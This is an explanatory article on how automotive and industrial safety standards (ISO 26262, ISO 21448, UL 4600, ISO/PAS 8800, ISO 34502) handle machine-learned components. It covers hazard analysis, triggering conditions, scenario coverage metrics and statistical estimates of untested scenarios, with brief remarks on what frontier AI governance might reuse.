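# How industrial AI safety standards handle learned components, and what frontier AI governance can reuse

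## Why do learned components need safety standards of their own?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. A typical example is the neural network that marks pedestrians and cyclists in a car's camera images. For decades, makers of cars, aircraft, industrial machines and medical devices have followed safety standards, published documents that set out what a developer must do and record before a product counts as safe enough. Most of these standards date from when people wrote all of a product's software line by line, and many of their methods depend on software being written that way.

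Since 2019, standards bodies have issued several documents to close the gap. The best known come from the car industry. ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but are inadequate for a situation. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies; UL is an American safety organisation.) All three build on an older discipline, functional safety, and are hard to understand without some knowledge of it.

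### How functional safety works

Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The general standard is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2010). One of its main objectives is to help individual industries write their own standards. ISO 26262 is the resulting standard for road vehicles, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018).

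In that definition, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that follows the vehicle ahead too closely. Risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts", wording that ISO (2022) repeats in the public preview of ISO 21448. The method therefore depends on a moral judgement, and the definition of unreasonable risk contains no number.

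For automatic emergency braking, engineers first list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, such as the car braking hard for no reason or failing to brake for a person. They then rate each event by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how likely the driver is to avert it (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent).

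For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal, such as "no unintended hard braking". They break the goal down into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on specific hardware and software. Engineers draw this process as a V, with design running down the left side and testing running up the right. They design in increasing detail, checking each level against the one above, then test the finished parts and finally the assembled system. They can trace every requirement back to a hazard and forward to the code and tests that satisfy it.

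Some faults will still occur, because hardware fails at random and designers make mistakes, so engineers also build in ways to control faults. In one arrangement ISO mentions, two processors do the same work and the system compares their outputs cycle by cycle. A mismatch reveals a fault, and the system can then move to a safe state.

The paperwork ends in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that, under ISO 26262, developers make this argument for software mainly by showing that their work was rigorous enough, rather than by measuring the program's error rate. The ASIL determines how much rigour is enough. This approach is reasonable as long as rigour in writing and checking code does make dangerous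 errors rare.

### A camera that misses a pedestrian although nothing is broken

Suppose that at dusk, a car with camera-based emergency braking approaches a person in a wheelchair who is half hidden by a parked van. The lens is clean, the processor calculates correctly and the software runs as its developers installed it. But the neural network does not detect the person, and the car does not brake in time.

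The hazard analysis covers this adequately, since "fails to brake for a person" was on the list, but the requirement is hard to specify. Salay and Czarnecki try to make the example requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" exact. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule excludes a person in a wheelchair. Nearly every pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but so are many other things. The rules also use words like "leg" and "arm", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian" is. Developers use machine learning for this task because nobody can write the specification.

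Salay and Czarnecki think the training images cannot serve as the specification. A training set covers only the inputs it contains, not the possibly infinite set that a specification covers. Dangerous cases are often rare, so the training set may hold few of them, and the streets may change after data collection ends.

A learned component also has no readable code to review. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line that handles a case and see that it is wrong. A trained network is a very large collection of numbers, and no single number is the rule about wheelchairs. Engineers therefore can't trace a hazard to a complete written requirement, or a requirement to the code that implements it.

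The network's errors also differ from hardware failures. Engineers can estimate how often a worn part will fail from the part itself, but the network's failure rate depends on what is in front of the camera, so the same car may be safer in one city than in another. The usual kind of redundancy does not help either, because two processors that run the same network on the same image will make the same error.

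ISO 21448 has specific terms for such cases. The network has a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can contribute to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's central cause-and-effect model, the dusk, the wheelchair and the van together form the *triggering condition* that activates this insufficiency. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which an automated system is specified to work, for example motorways in daylight.

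A fault is a departure from the intended design. According to ISO, ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe, and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers hazard analysis, excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken.

ISO concedes in the same preview that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because their countermeasures differ. That seems the right reason, because an engineer who finds a fault knows what the correct design was and can restore it. In the case of the missed wheelchair, there is no correct design to restore, so the developer has to improve the function, add another sensor or restrict where the system may operate.

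Conventional components can have insufficiencies too. A radar with too short a range has one, for example, and ISO 21448 covers it. Machine learning makes the problem much larger because insufficiencies are harder to find by reading the design.

Vehicles with learned components often also operate without a driver, and the two changes are easy to confuse. When nobody is driving, the rating for how well the driver can avert harm has no obvious meaning, even if people wrote all of the software by hand. Shinde and colleagues propose replacing the driver's reaction with measures of how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup system and how well other road users can anticipate it.

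### How much of ISO 26262 stopped working

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, took up the problem early. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, they examined how using machine learning affects the standard's safety life cycle and recommended ways to adapt the standard.

The longer study by Salay and Czarnecki a year later put numbers on the problem. It counted 83 software methods in the standard and asked what happens when one of two things is missing, a specification or an implementation that people can interpret. They scored verification methods (checking a design or its code against requirements) and testing methods separately, with the formula

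S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

Here m runs over the methods of one kind. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(m,a) is 1 for a method that the standard recommends at integrity level a, and 2 for one that it highly recommends. Averaged over the four levels, the results were these:

- Without a specification, but with an interpretable implementation, 50% of the weighted verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain.
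- With a specification, but without an interpretable implementation, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain.

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but it can hardly score better than the worse figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of verification and half of testing remain.

These figures are out of date because the study examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which ISO replaced in December 2018. The study also counted methods, and losing half the methods need not mean losing half the safety. Still, the pattern explains much about the newer standards. Testing works far better than inspection when the code is unreadable, so these standards focus largely on tests and whether the tests cover enough.

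Salay and Czarnecki first proposed a decision gate, without calling for developers to abandon ISO 26262: if engineers can completely specify a safety requirement, they must program the component that meets it instead of training one. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes that test because suitable sensors and signal processing can meet it, and a car that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians. Pedestrian detection fails the test only where the car has to know which obstacle is a person.

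For what remains, they asked for a specification of the data set and for the strongest *partial* specification that engineers can write. One useful form is an invariance, F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, if g shifts an image I one pixel to the right, the classifier F should give the same answer. Engineers can use this rule to check the trained network. It covers every image, including those that nobody collected, though it does not define a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 later tailored ISO 26262 to AI.

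The 2018 study assumes that learning is confined to individual components inside a conventionally designed system. It excludes "end-to-end" designs, in which a single model turns sensor readings directly into steering and braking commands. This restriction matters more now than it did in 2018.

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view of the older methods from general safety engineering in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They argue that established principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still hold for autonomous systems, but that the existing methods need additions and revisions. On that view, learned components need extra standards, and the old ones still apply to the brakes, the wiring and the processor.

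### The main documents

The documents also differ in authority. An international standard has gone through the full round of national comment and voting. A publicly available specification (PAS) needs less agreement, so it can come into use sooner. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but it covers a subject on which the technology or the consensus is still unsettled. A technical report contains information and no requirements. None of these documents is law, and conformity is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

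| Document | What it covers | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in any industry | 2010 (edition 2) | International standard |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | December 2018 (edition 2) | International standard |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functional insufficiencies in road vehicles | June 2022 | International standard |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving | 2022 | International standard |
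| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision | March 2023 (edition 3) | Standard from a US body |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in road vehicles, mainly machine learning | December 2024 | Publicly available specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety across industries | January 2024 | Technical report |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | Requirements for AI in functional safety | Project registered May 2024 | Technical specification, in development |

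Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) summarised the scope of TR 5469 while it was still a draft. The entry for TS 22440-1 is based on the project listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*.

Many of these standards are under revision, but the table lists the current editions of ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800. The next edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and its scope so far matches the 2022 text. The American National Standards Institute's store lists the third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. That edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

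ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the document to watch because ISO lists it as "to be revised". On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a full international standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is meant to define the vocabulary, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* the general requirements and the life cycle. ISO 21448 was also published first as a PAS, in 2019, and became an international standard in 2022.

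The older standards are also being revised. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to a listing of the IEC project. A third edition of ISO 26262 is in working draft, according to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast a release no earlier than 2027, with updates for artificial intelligence.

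### Why people who oversee general-purpose AI read them

General-purpose AI means a model that can perform many different tasks, and the most capable of these models are called frontier AI. People who oversee them face a harder version of the wheelchair problem. Nobody can fully specify a good answer to every possible request, reviewers cannot work out the model's reasoning from its numbers, and whether the model does harm depends on what a user types. The car industry has had to decide under similar conditions when a product may go on sale. McDermid and colleagues observed in 2024 that most attention in AI safety went to non-physical harms such as bias, and that physical harm had received less attention outside the standards bodies.

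These standards are far from a perfect fit for frontier models, as their scope statements show. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the car, but it excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which are among the main worries about frontier models. UL 4600 goes further by including reasonably foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, but it leaves the details of information security to others (UL 2023). Both standards also concern a vehicle with a known job, whose developer can declare that it will not drive in snow.

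## How does ISO 21448 search for hazards nobody has foreseen?

Developers who apply ISO 21448 start from a causal model of how a car without any faults can hurt someone. The model divides the path to an accident into steps, so engineers can look for problems at each one.

### From a misread road sign to a collision

ISO illustrates the model with automatic emergency braking on a highway. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. With a few details added, the chain runs like this:

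1. A triggering condition occurs. ISO does not specify what makes the sign look like a vehicle, but a large metal sign on a bend, straight ahead of the radar, might do it.
2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, for example a classifier that is too inaccurate to tell signs from cars.
3. The perception element produces an *output insufficiency*, ISO's term for the inadequate output of a single element. Here it reports a stationary car where there is none.
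4. The brakes respond, and the vehicle as a whole shows *hazardous behaviour*: it stops sharply on a clear road.
5. Another car is following closely. Hazardous behaviour under conditions in which it can lead to harm is a *hazardous event*.
6. The driver behind cannot stop in time, and the collision injures someone.

Engineers can break the chain in several places. If the radar alone can start the braking, ISO calls its weakness a single-point functional insufficiency. If braking also requires confirmation from the camera, the radar's weakness becomes a multiple-point functional insufficiency, which leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a weakness in the camera. This helps as long as the same sign does not mislead both sensors.

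The chain also shows which probabilities developers need. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the standard separates how often a triggering condition occurs from how often the car is in a scenario where the hazard can do harm. Developers who want to use low exposure to argue that the risk is low must account for any statistical dependence between the two. If T is the misread sign and S is a car close behind, the probability of both is P(S)·P(T|S), which equals P(S)·P(T) only if they are independent. Large signs tend to be on busy motorways, where a car close behind is also likely, so multiplying the two separate rates would underestimate the risk.

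Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, object that the model has no concept of an error that lasts. An object detector that misses an obstacle in one camera frame usually does no harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later. If the detector keeps missing the obstacle throughout the approach, the car crashes. They therefore propose describing errors as patterns over time, such as the total duration of missed detections during an approach. The standard also lacks a definition of "hazardous behaviour", a term it uses throughout, so Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) had to write their own in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*.

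### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts all relevant scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: the developers know that a certain sign on a bend sets off the brakes | Area 1: the developers have shown that the car handles ordinary signs |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: some other object would also set off the brakes, and nobody has noticed | Area 4: the car would cope with a situation nobody has considered |

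Developers try to shrink the areas of known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They evaluate the known scenarios one by one and modify the function where the risk is too high. Reichenbächer and colleagues say that the unknown scenarios require statistical testing.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how scenarios move between the areas, using the 2019 version of the standard. Identifying a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating the hazard moves it to area 1. A good search therefore lengthens the list of known hazards at first, so judging projects by how short that list is would reward teams for searching less.

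In ISO's diagram, the size of an area stands for the number of scenarios in it and not for their risk. If risk means expected harm, the risk from area 3 is

R₃ = Σ p(s)·h(s)·v(s)

Here s ranges over the unknown hazardous scenarios, p(s) is how often the vehicle meets scenario s, h(s) is the probability that harm follows, and v(s) is the severity of that harm. Thousands of very rare scenarios may add less to this sum than one that occurs every wet evening.

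Developers can estimate the total rate of hazardous behavior from unknown scenarios (area 3) by driving in representative traffic and recording how often the vehicle behaves hazardously in ways they had not predicted. They cannot calculate this total by adding up the rates for individual scenarios, because writing a scenario down makes it known and removes it from area 3. The number of scenarios is also not well defined, since speed, distance and light vary continuously and the count depends on how finely someone divides them. The estimate has a margin of error and holds only for traffic like the traffic they sampled.

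### From specification to release

ISO's free preview of the 2022 text ends after the definitions, but several papers paraphrase the later clauses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through them in order, using emergency braking as its example.

Under clause 5, developers specify the function and its design, including the operational design domain and the rules by which the vehicle may act. Under clause 6, they look for hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle without yet asking about causes. Unintended braking, for example, can cause a rear-end collision or make passengers fall. Developers may drop a behaviour from the analysis if each of its hazards is either generally controllable or harmless. Unintended braking stays in because rear-end collisions are neither. The analysis explicitly extends beyond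 the operational design domain, because a car can end up outside it. Developers also set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk at this stage.

Under clause 7, developers search for the causes of hazards, namely functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and then decide whether the system can be safe enough as designed. If it can't, they change it under clause 8. They can improve a component, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or make a foreseeable misuse harder. They then repeat the analysis from clause 5, because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, a car that brakes only when radar and camera agree will brake needlessly for fewer road signs, but it may also brake for fewer pedestrians.

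Clause 9 covers the test plan. Developers must justify their choice of methods and the effort they put into each, and the plan must consider sufficient coverage of the relevant scenarios. They then test the known scenarios under clause 10, checking sensing, planning and actuation separately before the integrated system. Clause 11 requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as Reichenbächer and colleagues quote it. Under clause 12, reviewers examine the results of all the earlier work and the argument built on them, and recommend whether to release the function. Before release, developers must also have a process for monitoring vehicles in the field.

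If a result at any of these stages misses the acceptance criteria, the team returns to clause 8. A hazard first found in road testing can reopen the whole specification, so developers have a strong incentive to search thoroughly through analysis beforehand.

### Methods for finding triggering conditions

Under ISO 21448, developers choose their own search methods. They can start from a known weakness and look for scenarios that would expose it, or start from the operating environment and look for conditions that might disrupt the system.

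System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson introduced, treats an accident as a failure of control. Graubohm and colleagues applied it to one hazard of a driverless car, getting too close to a pedestrian. They first named two behaviours that could cause this, failing to stop for a person in the car's lane and swerving out of the lane towards a person nearby. They then drew the car as a control structure of sensors, controllers, actuators and the processes these act on. For each command, they asked what would happen if a controller did not give it, gave a wrong one, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or not long enough.

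This produced a list of 14 unsafe control actions. The team expanded these into scenarios that explain how a controller could act that way, for instance because a sensor passed it false data. They then looked for conditions in the surroundings that could cause the false data. Working backwards from an unsafe action gives engineers a reason to consider dusk or a parked van, a reason they would not have if they listed triggering conditions from scratch.

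STPA starts from a list of hazards that the analysts write themselves, although Graubohm and colleagues cite four publications that suggest the method can find hazards. If the analysts forget that a car can swerve, the rest of the analysis omits every unsafe command that leads only to swerving. Graubohm and colleagues also criticise the worked example in ISO's annex for ending with a list of causal factors instead of full scenarios. They think this could confine the search to weaknesses that engineers already know.

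Experts can also start their analysis from the assumptions in a specification. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, analysed software that plans a car's path on German motorways. Their initial specification assumed that there are no pedestrians, that all vehicles drive forwards, that the map is fully accurate and that the list of nearby objects is complete. Analysts can look for hazards by considering how each assumption could fail. For example, a driver walking away from a breakdown would violate the first, and a lorry reversing on the hard shoulder would violate the second. The analysis produced a structured list of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and a revised design.

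In an injection test, engineers can deliberately introduce a condition, such as glare or heavy rain, and see whether the perception system still works. They can also introduce the error itself, by deleting an obstacle from the detector's output and watching what the car does. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use models to do a version of this, starting from a hazardous behaviour, such as an interruption in braking, and calculating backwards which patterns of error would produce it. The result is an upper limit on how often the detector may make such errors.

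Error injection is especially useful against unforeseen causes, because engineers do not need to know why the detector might fail. If a crash follows whenever the detector loses a stationary car for more than a certain time, they can design for that limit before they know which paint colour or weather causes the loss. Somebody still has to estimate how often such losses will happen on real roads.

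ISO's recommended methods for unknown scenarios include varying scenario parameters systematically or at random, exploring real traffic, and testing fleets over long periods. Random variation can produce combinations that no engineer would write down, but it only varies the parameters someone chose. A simulator with settings for rain, speed and distance will never put a mattress on the road. Real driving has no such limit, but it is slow and expensive, and rare scenarios may not appear at all. Betschinske and colleagues assessed published ways of reducing the amount of driving and found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace it.

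Language models now generate scenarios as well. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that turns their descriptions into layouts for a 3D simulation and flags an area 3 scenario if the navigation software violates a safety boundary. The label slightly overstates the result, because discovering a scenario moves it to area 2, and the search can find only scenes that a language model can describe and the simulator can reproduce.

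### Misuse, abuse and attack

People can also contribute to an accident. ISO 21448 defines misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend, and distinguishes two forms by where they occur in the causal chain.

Direct misuse can set off the hazardous behaviour. If a driver switches on a highway function in a town, the car may fail to react to a stop sign. The driver's action is then a triggering condition, or part of one, and developers look for it under clause 7. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without causing the hazardous behaviour. A sleeping driver cannot correct the car's mistake, and a passenger without a seat belt will suffer worse injuries.

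ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that steers while the driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the assistant choose a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and another condition keeps the camera from detecting this. ISO classes the camera's weakness as a functional insufficiency in its own right. So if the driver's inattention was reasonably foreseeable, the manufacturer cannot end its analysis by blaming the driver.

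ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, even when it is easy to foresee. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated for comment gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cyberattacks. These exclusions suit the standard's methods, because statistical testing measures how often something goes wrong in ordinary traffic. An attacker looks for an input that causes a failure and then repeats it, so the input's frequency in normal use is a poor guide to how often it will occur.

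### What the standard contains on machine learning

The introduction to ISO 21448 gives three example causes of hazardous behaviour: the system cannot perceive its environment correctly, it is not robust when inputs or conditions vary, or it makes unexpected decisions. ISO adds that these are particularly relevant to machine learning. In the 2022 edition, a table that assigns sources of hazard to standards lists the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms under ISO 21448. The 2021 draft of the table does not include this entry.

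The more detailed guidance, about six pages in the draft, is in Annex D.2, which is informative, so developers need not follow it to conform. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues report in *Introducing The ML FMEA* that the annex describes the need to analyse the offline training process, and that the standard tells developers to look for insufficiencies in the specification of machine learning and in the measurement data used for it. But they found no specific techniques for doing so in ISO 21448 or the other standards they reviewed. Their own method applies an established way of analysing manufacturing processes to eleven steps of model development. At the data collection step, for example, a delay can mean that engineers train the model on data from the wrong season.

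A more basic feature of the approach, already present in the 2019 version, is that it explicitly allows for situations missing from the training data (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). The standard leaves most questions about the data and the model to other documents, such as ISO/PAS 8800.

### Which activities have research behind them?

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, examined how well research supports this work. They narrowed 1,014 search results to 51 papers, published between 2018 and 2023, by removing duplicates, applying exclusion criteria, assessing quality, and dropping papers that overlapped or added little. They grouped the papers by theme and compared 14 approaches but did not count the papers for each clause of the standard, so the review shows only roughly where support is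 strong.

Researchers have developed the most methods for analysing hazards, finding their causes and generating test scenarios. They have adapted STPA, modelled chains of causes with Bayesian networks, collected difficult scenes for testing perception, and used genetic algorithms to generate critical scenarios. Many of these methods depend on expert judgement or on data that may not exist for a new vehicle. Some studies rely on a German database that may not represent accidents in other countries, and several methods have not been tested on real roads.

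Patel and colleagues identify two main research gaps: a limited focus on human factors and a lack of unified criteria for evaluating safety measures. The limited focus on human factors is a problem for ISO 21448 because the standard covers foreseeable misuse. The lack of unified criteria affects the release decision more, because two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

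Coverage is also uneven within clause 7. Conrad and Schildbach found that earlier studies of triggering conditions included little analysis of planning, where a car can make a poor decision even though it has sensed everything correctly. One study of adaptive cruise control, for instance, covered only the sensing.

### Unknown to whom?

"Unknown" arguably describes the developers more than the road. A scenario may be in area 3 for a new company and in area 2 for a competitor that encountered it years ago. In notes to its definitions, ISO states that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", which ties knowledge to a time but not to a particular group of people. A careless team could therefore identify few hazards and believe its car was safe.

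Clause 11 partly addresses hazards nobody has foreseen. The rate at which a vehicle brakes needlessly in representative traffic does not depend on what its developers know. If they overlooked a kind of sign that triggers braking, the car will still brake for it, and enough driving will reveal the problem.

But the tests are not fully independent of the earlier analysis. According to Betschinske and colleagues, developers derive a separate acceptance criterion and test target for each hazardous behaviour they identified under clause 6, so a behaviour they missed has neither. A test driver may still notice it, but the developers won't have planned the test mileage to measure it, and automatic logging may not record it. The same developers also decide which traffic counts as representative.

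The best remedy is knowledge from outside the team. ISO 21448's methods include analysing accident data and field experience and using databases of collected scenarios, which can reveal a hazard to a company before its own cars encounter it. An independent group can also repeat the search. If its list differs greatly from the first, both groups have probably missed many hazards. Close agreement is weaker evidence that they missed few, because engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Anyone reviewing a list of hazards therefore needs to know who searched, by what methods and for how long.

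## How can anyone tell whether enough scenarios have been tested?

ISO 21448 requires the test plan to consider whether the tests cover enough of the relevant scenarios. Developers can quantify this only if they can define complete coverage. Distance driven and the number of simulated runs do not work as measures, because both can always increase and no value amounts to 100%. A useful measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) takes these two conditions from earlier work on testing robots. To meet them, developers have to divide an unlimited variety of traffic into a finite number of parts.

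### Three levels of detail

Engineers start by breaking the operational design domain into factors, each with a few values. Lighting might be daylight, dusk, lit night or darkness, and the road surface might be dry, wet, snowy or icy. ISO 34505, part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), sorts the factors that make a scenario complex into six groups: the road, the infrastructure, temporary changes and events, objects such as other road users, the environment, and digital information.

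They then describe what happens within those conditions. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of description, which the industry still uses. Their example is a car that follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. The numbers here are only illustrative:

- A *functional scenario* is the description in words, as in the previous sentence but one.
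- A *logical scenario* gives a range for each quantity: the truck drives at 60 to 90 km/h, the gap is 15 to 80 m, and the curve has a radius of 600 to 3,000 m.
- A *concrete scenario* fixes every value: 80 km/h, 35 m and 900 m. A simulator or a test track can run it.

Menzel and colleagues needed several levels because the stages of development have contradictory requirements. Experts looking for hazards have to discuss scenarios in ordinary language, while a test must use exact values so that someone else can repeat it. ISO's vocabulary has since added a fourth level, the *abstract scenario*, between scenarios described in words and those given as ranges of values. FAME's *Abstract scenario* (2025), an entry in an online taxonomy, defines it as a formalised description derived from the functional scenario.

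ISO 34505 notes that any concrete scenario with exact values for continuous quantities has zero probability. Testers therefore have to measure coverage over groups of scenarios.

### The ISO documents on test scenarios

ISO has published five standards on this work under the common title *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

| Standard | What it covers | Published |
|---|---|---|
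| ISO 34501 | Vocabulary | October 2022 |
| ISO 34502 | Framework for scenario-based safety evaluation | November 2022 |
| ISO 34503 | How to specify an operational design domain | 2023 |
| ISO 34504 | Categories of scenarios, with tags to label them | 2024 |
| ISO 34505 | Evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases | June 2025 |

The central standard is ISO 34502, and ISO still lists its first edition as current. Developers must apply it together with ISO 21448. According to the standard's official preview, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), developers set safety objectives for the tests, define the range of relevant scenarios, and look for risk factors within it. They then choose concrete tests, assign each to a simulator, a track or a road, and evaluate the results. The framework applies only to limited-access highways, so it does not cover a robotaxi in a city, and it also excludes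 misuse.

The framework's main method derives scenarios from traffic rather than from the car's design. It considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leaves out anything specific to one design. ISO's example of such an omission is a machine-learning algorithm's limited ability to classify objects. A regulator can therefore apply the same scenarios to every manufacturer's car. But ISO leaves the learned component's weaknesses to analysis under ISO 21448, so a catalogue made this way can cover traffic thoroughly and still miss situations that a particular network handles badly.

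### What a coverage percentage counts

De Gelder and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measure how well a scenario database covers the factors of an ODD by attaching tags to scenarios. Their formula is

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(t,c)) / (n·T·K)

Here N(t,c) is the number of scenarios of category c that carry tag t, T is the number of tags, K is the number of categories, and n is the number of examples the developers want for each pair of tag and category. The minimum prevents thousands of examples of one pair from making up for the absence of another.

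They tried this on highD, a public set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. Software extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as a car cutting in, and the team used 18 tags for the types, positions and movements of vehicles. All 180 pairings of a category with a tag had at least 10 examples, which gives 100% coverage for n = 10. For n = 100, their counts give about 97%, because nine pairings have fewer than 100 examples. None of the tags refers to weather or pedestrians, so a database with no rain could score 100%.

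A separate measure is how much of the recorded data the scenario categories cover. At first, about 75% of the moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, the ego vehicle (the one under study) often had no relevant vehicle near it. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100% without any new recording or test. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect. A reviewer therefore needs the list of categories to interpret the percentage.

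For logical scenarios, developers can divide each parameter's range into intervals and count how many contain a test. If they split a gap of 15 to 80 m into 13 intervals of 5 m and test 12 of them, they cover 92% of that range. But they may have tested all the short gaps on dry roads and all the long ones on wet roads. To rule this out, they also have to count the combinations of gap and road condition they have tested.

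### Why pairs are affordable and full combinations are not

Suppose an ODD has ten factors with four values each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and at one minute per simulated run, a single computer would need about two years to test them all.

*Combinatorial testing* sets a smaller goal, for example that every *pair* of values appears together in at least one test. Ten factors form 10·9/2 = 45 pairs, and with four values per factor, each pair of factors has 4·4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are only 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs of values. At least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

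This method finds hazards that depend on one or two factors. The failure to detect the wheelchair user depended on three: dusk, a wheelchair and a parked van. A set of 30 tests might cover all 720 pairs, but it can include at most 30 of the 64 combinations of those three factors. Developers can instead require tests to cover all 120·64 = 7,680 triples. This takes at least 64 tests, which is still practical in simulation, but the tests could still miss a hazard that depends on four factors.

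The calculation also takes the ten factors and their values as given. If nobody lists clothing colour as a factor, 100% coverage of pairs gives no assurance about it. In a study of combinatorial testing that Patel and colleagues reviewed, the choice of parameters depended on expert knowledge. Menzel and colleagues observed that combinatorial methods can generate tests systematically but do not show how much coverage is meaningful.

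### Estimating what the database lacks

Traffic recordings can reveal types of scenario that no expert listed. They consist mostly of common events, which *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on assessing scenario coverage, puts down to how often events really occur and not to biased collection. Developers then want to know how much is still missing, and a method from statistics, *Good–Turing estimation*, gives a surprisingly simple answer. If n recorded scenarios include f₁ types that occur exactly once, then

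probability that the next scenario is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n

If the recordings are in random order, the last one was of a new type only if no other recording in the set has that type. The chance of this is f₁/n, and the chance that the next recording will be of a new type should be about the same.

Suppose that 20,000 recorded scenarios fall into 350 types, 40 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next scenario will be a new type is 40/20,000 = 0.2%, or one in 500.

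The estimate assumes that the recordings are independent samples of the traffic the car will meet. Ten scenarios from one traffic jam are not independent, and recordings made in summer don't represent driving in snow. Even under good conditions, the estimate can be somewhat low. *Forking* (2026) tested a version of it on text, predicting how often a familiar sequence of words would have a new continuation. The estimate followed the trend closely but was about 6 to 14% below the measured share.

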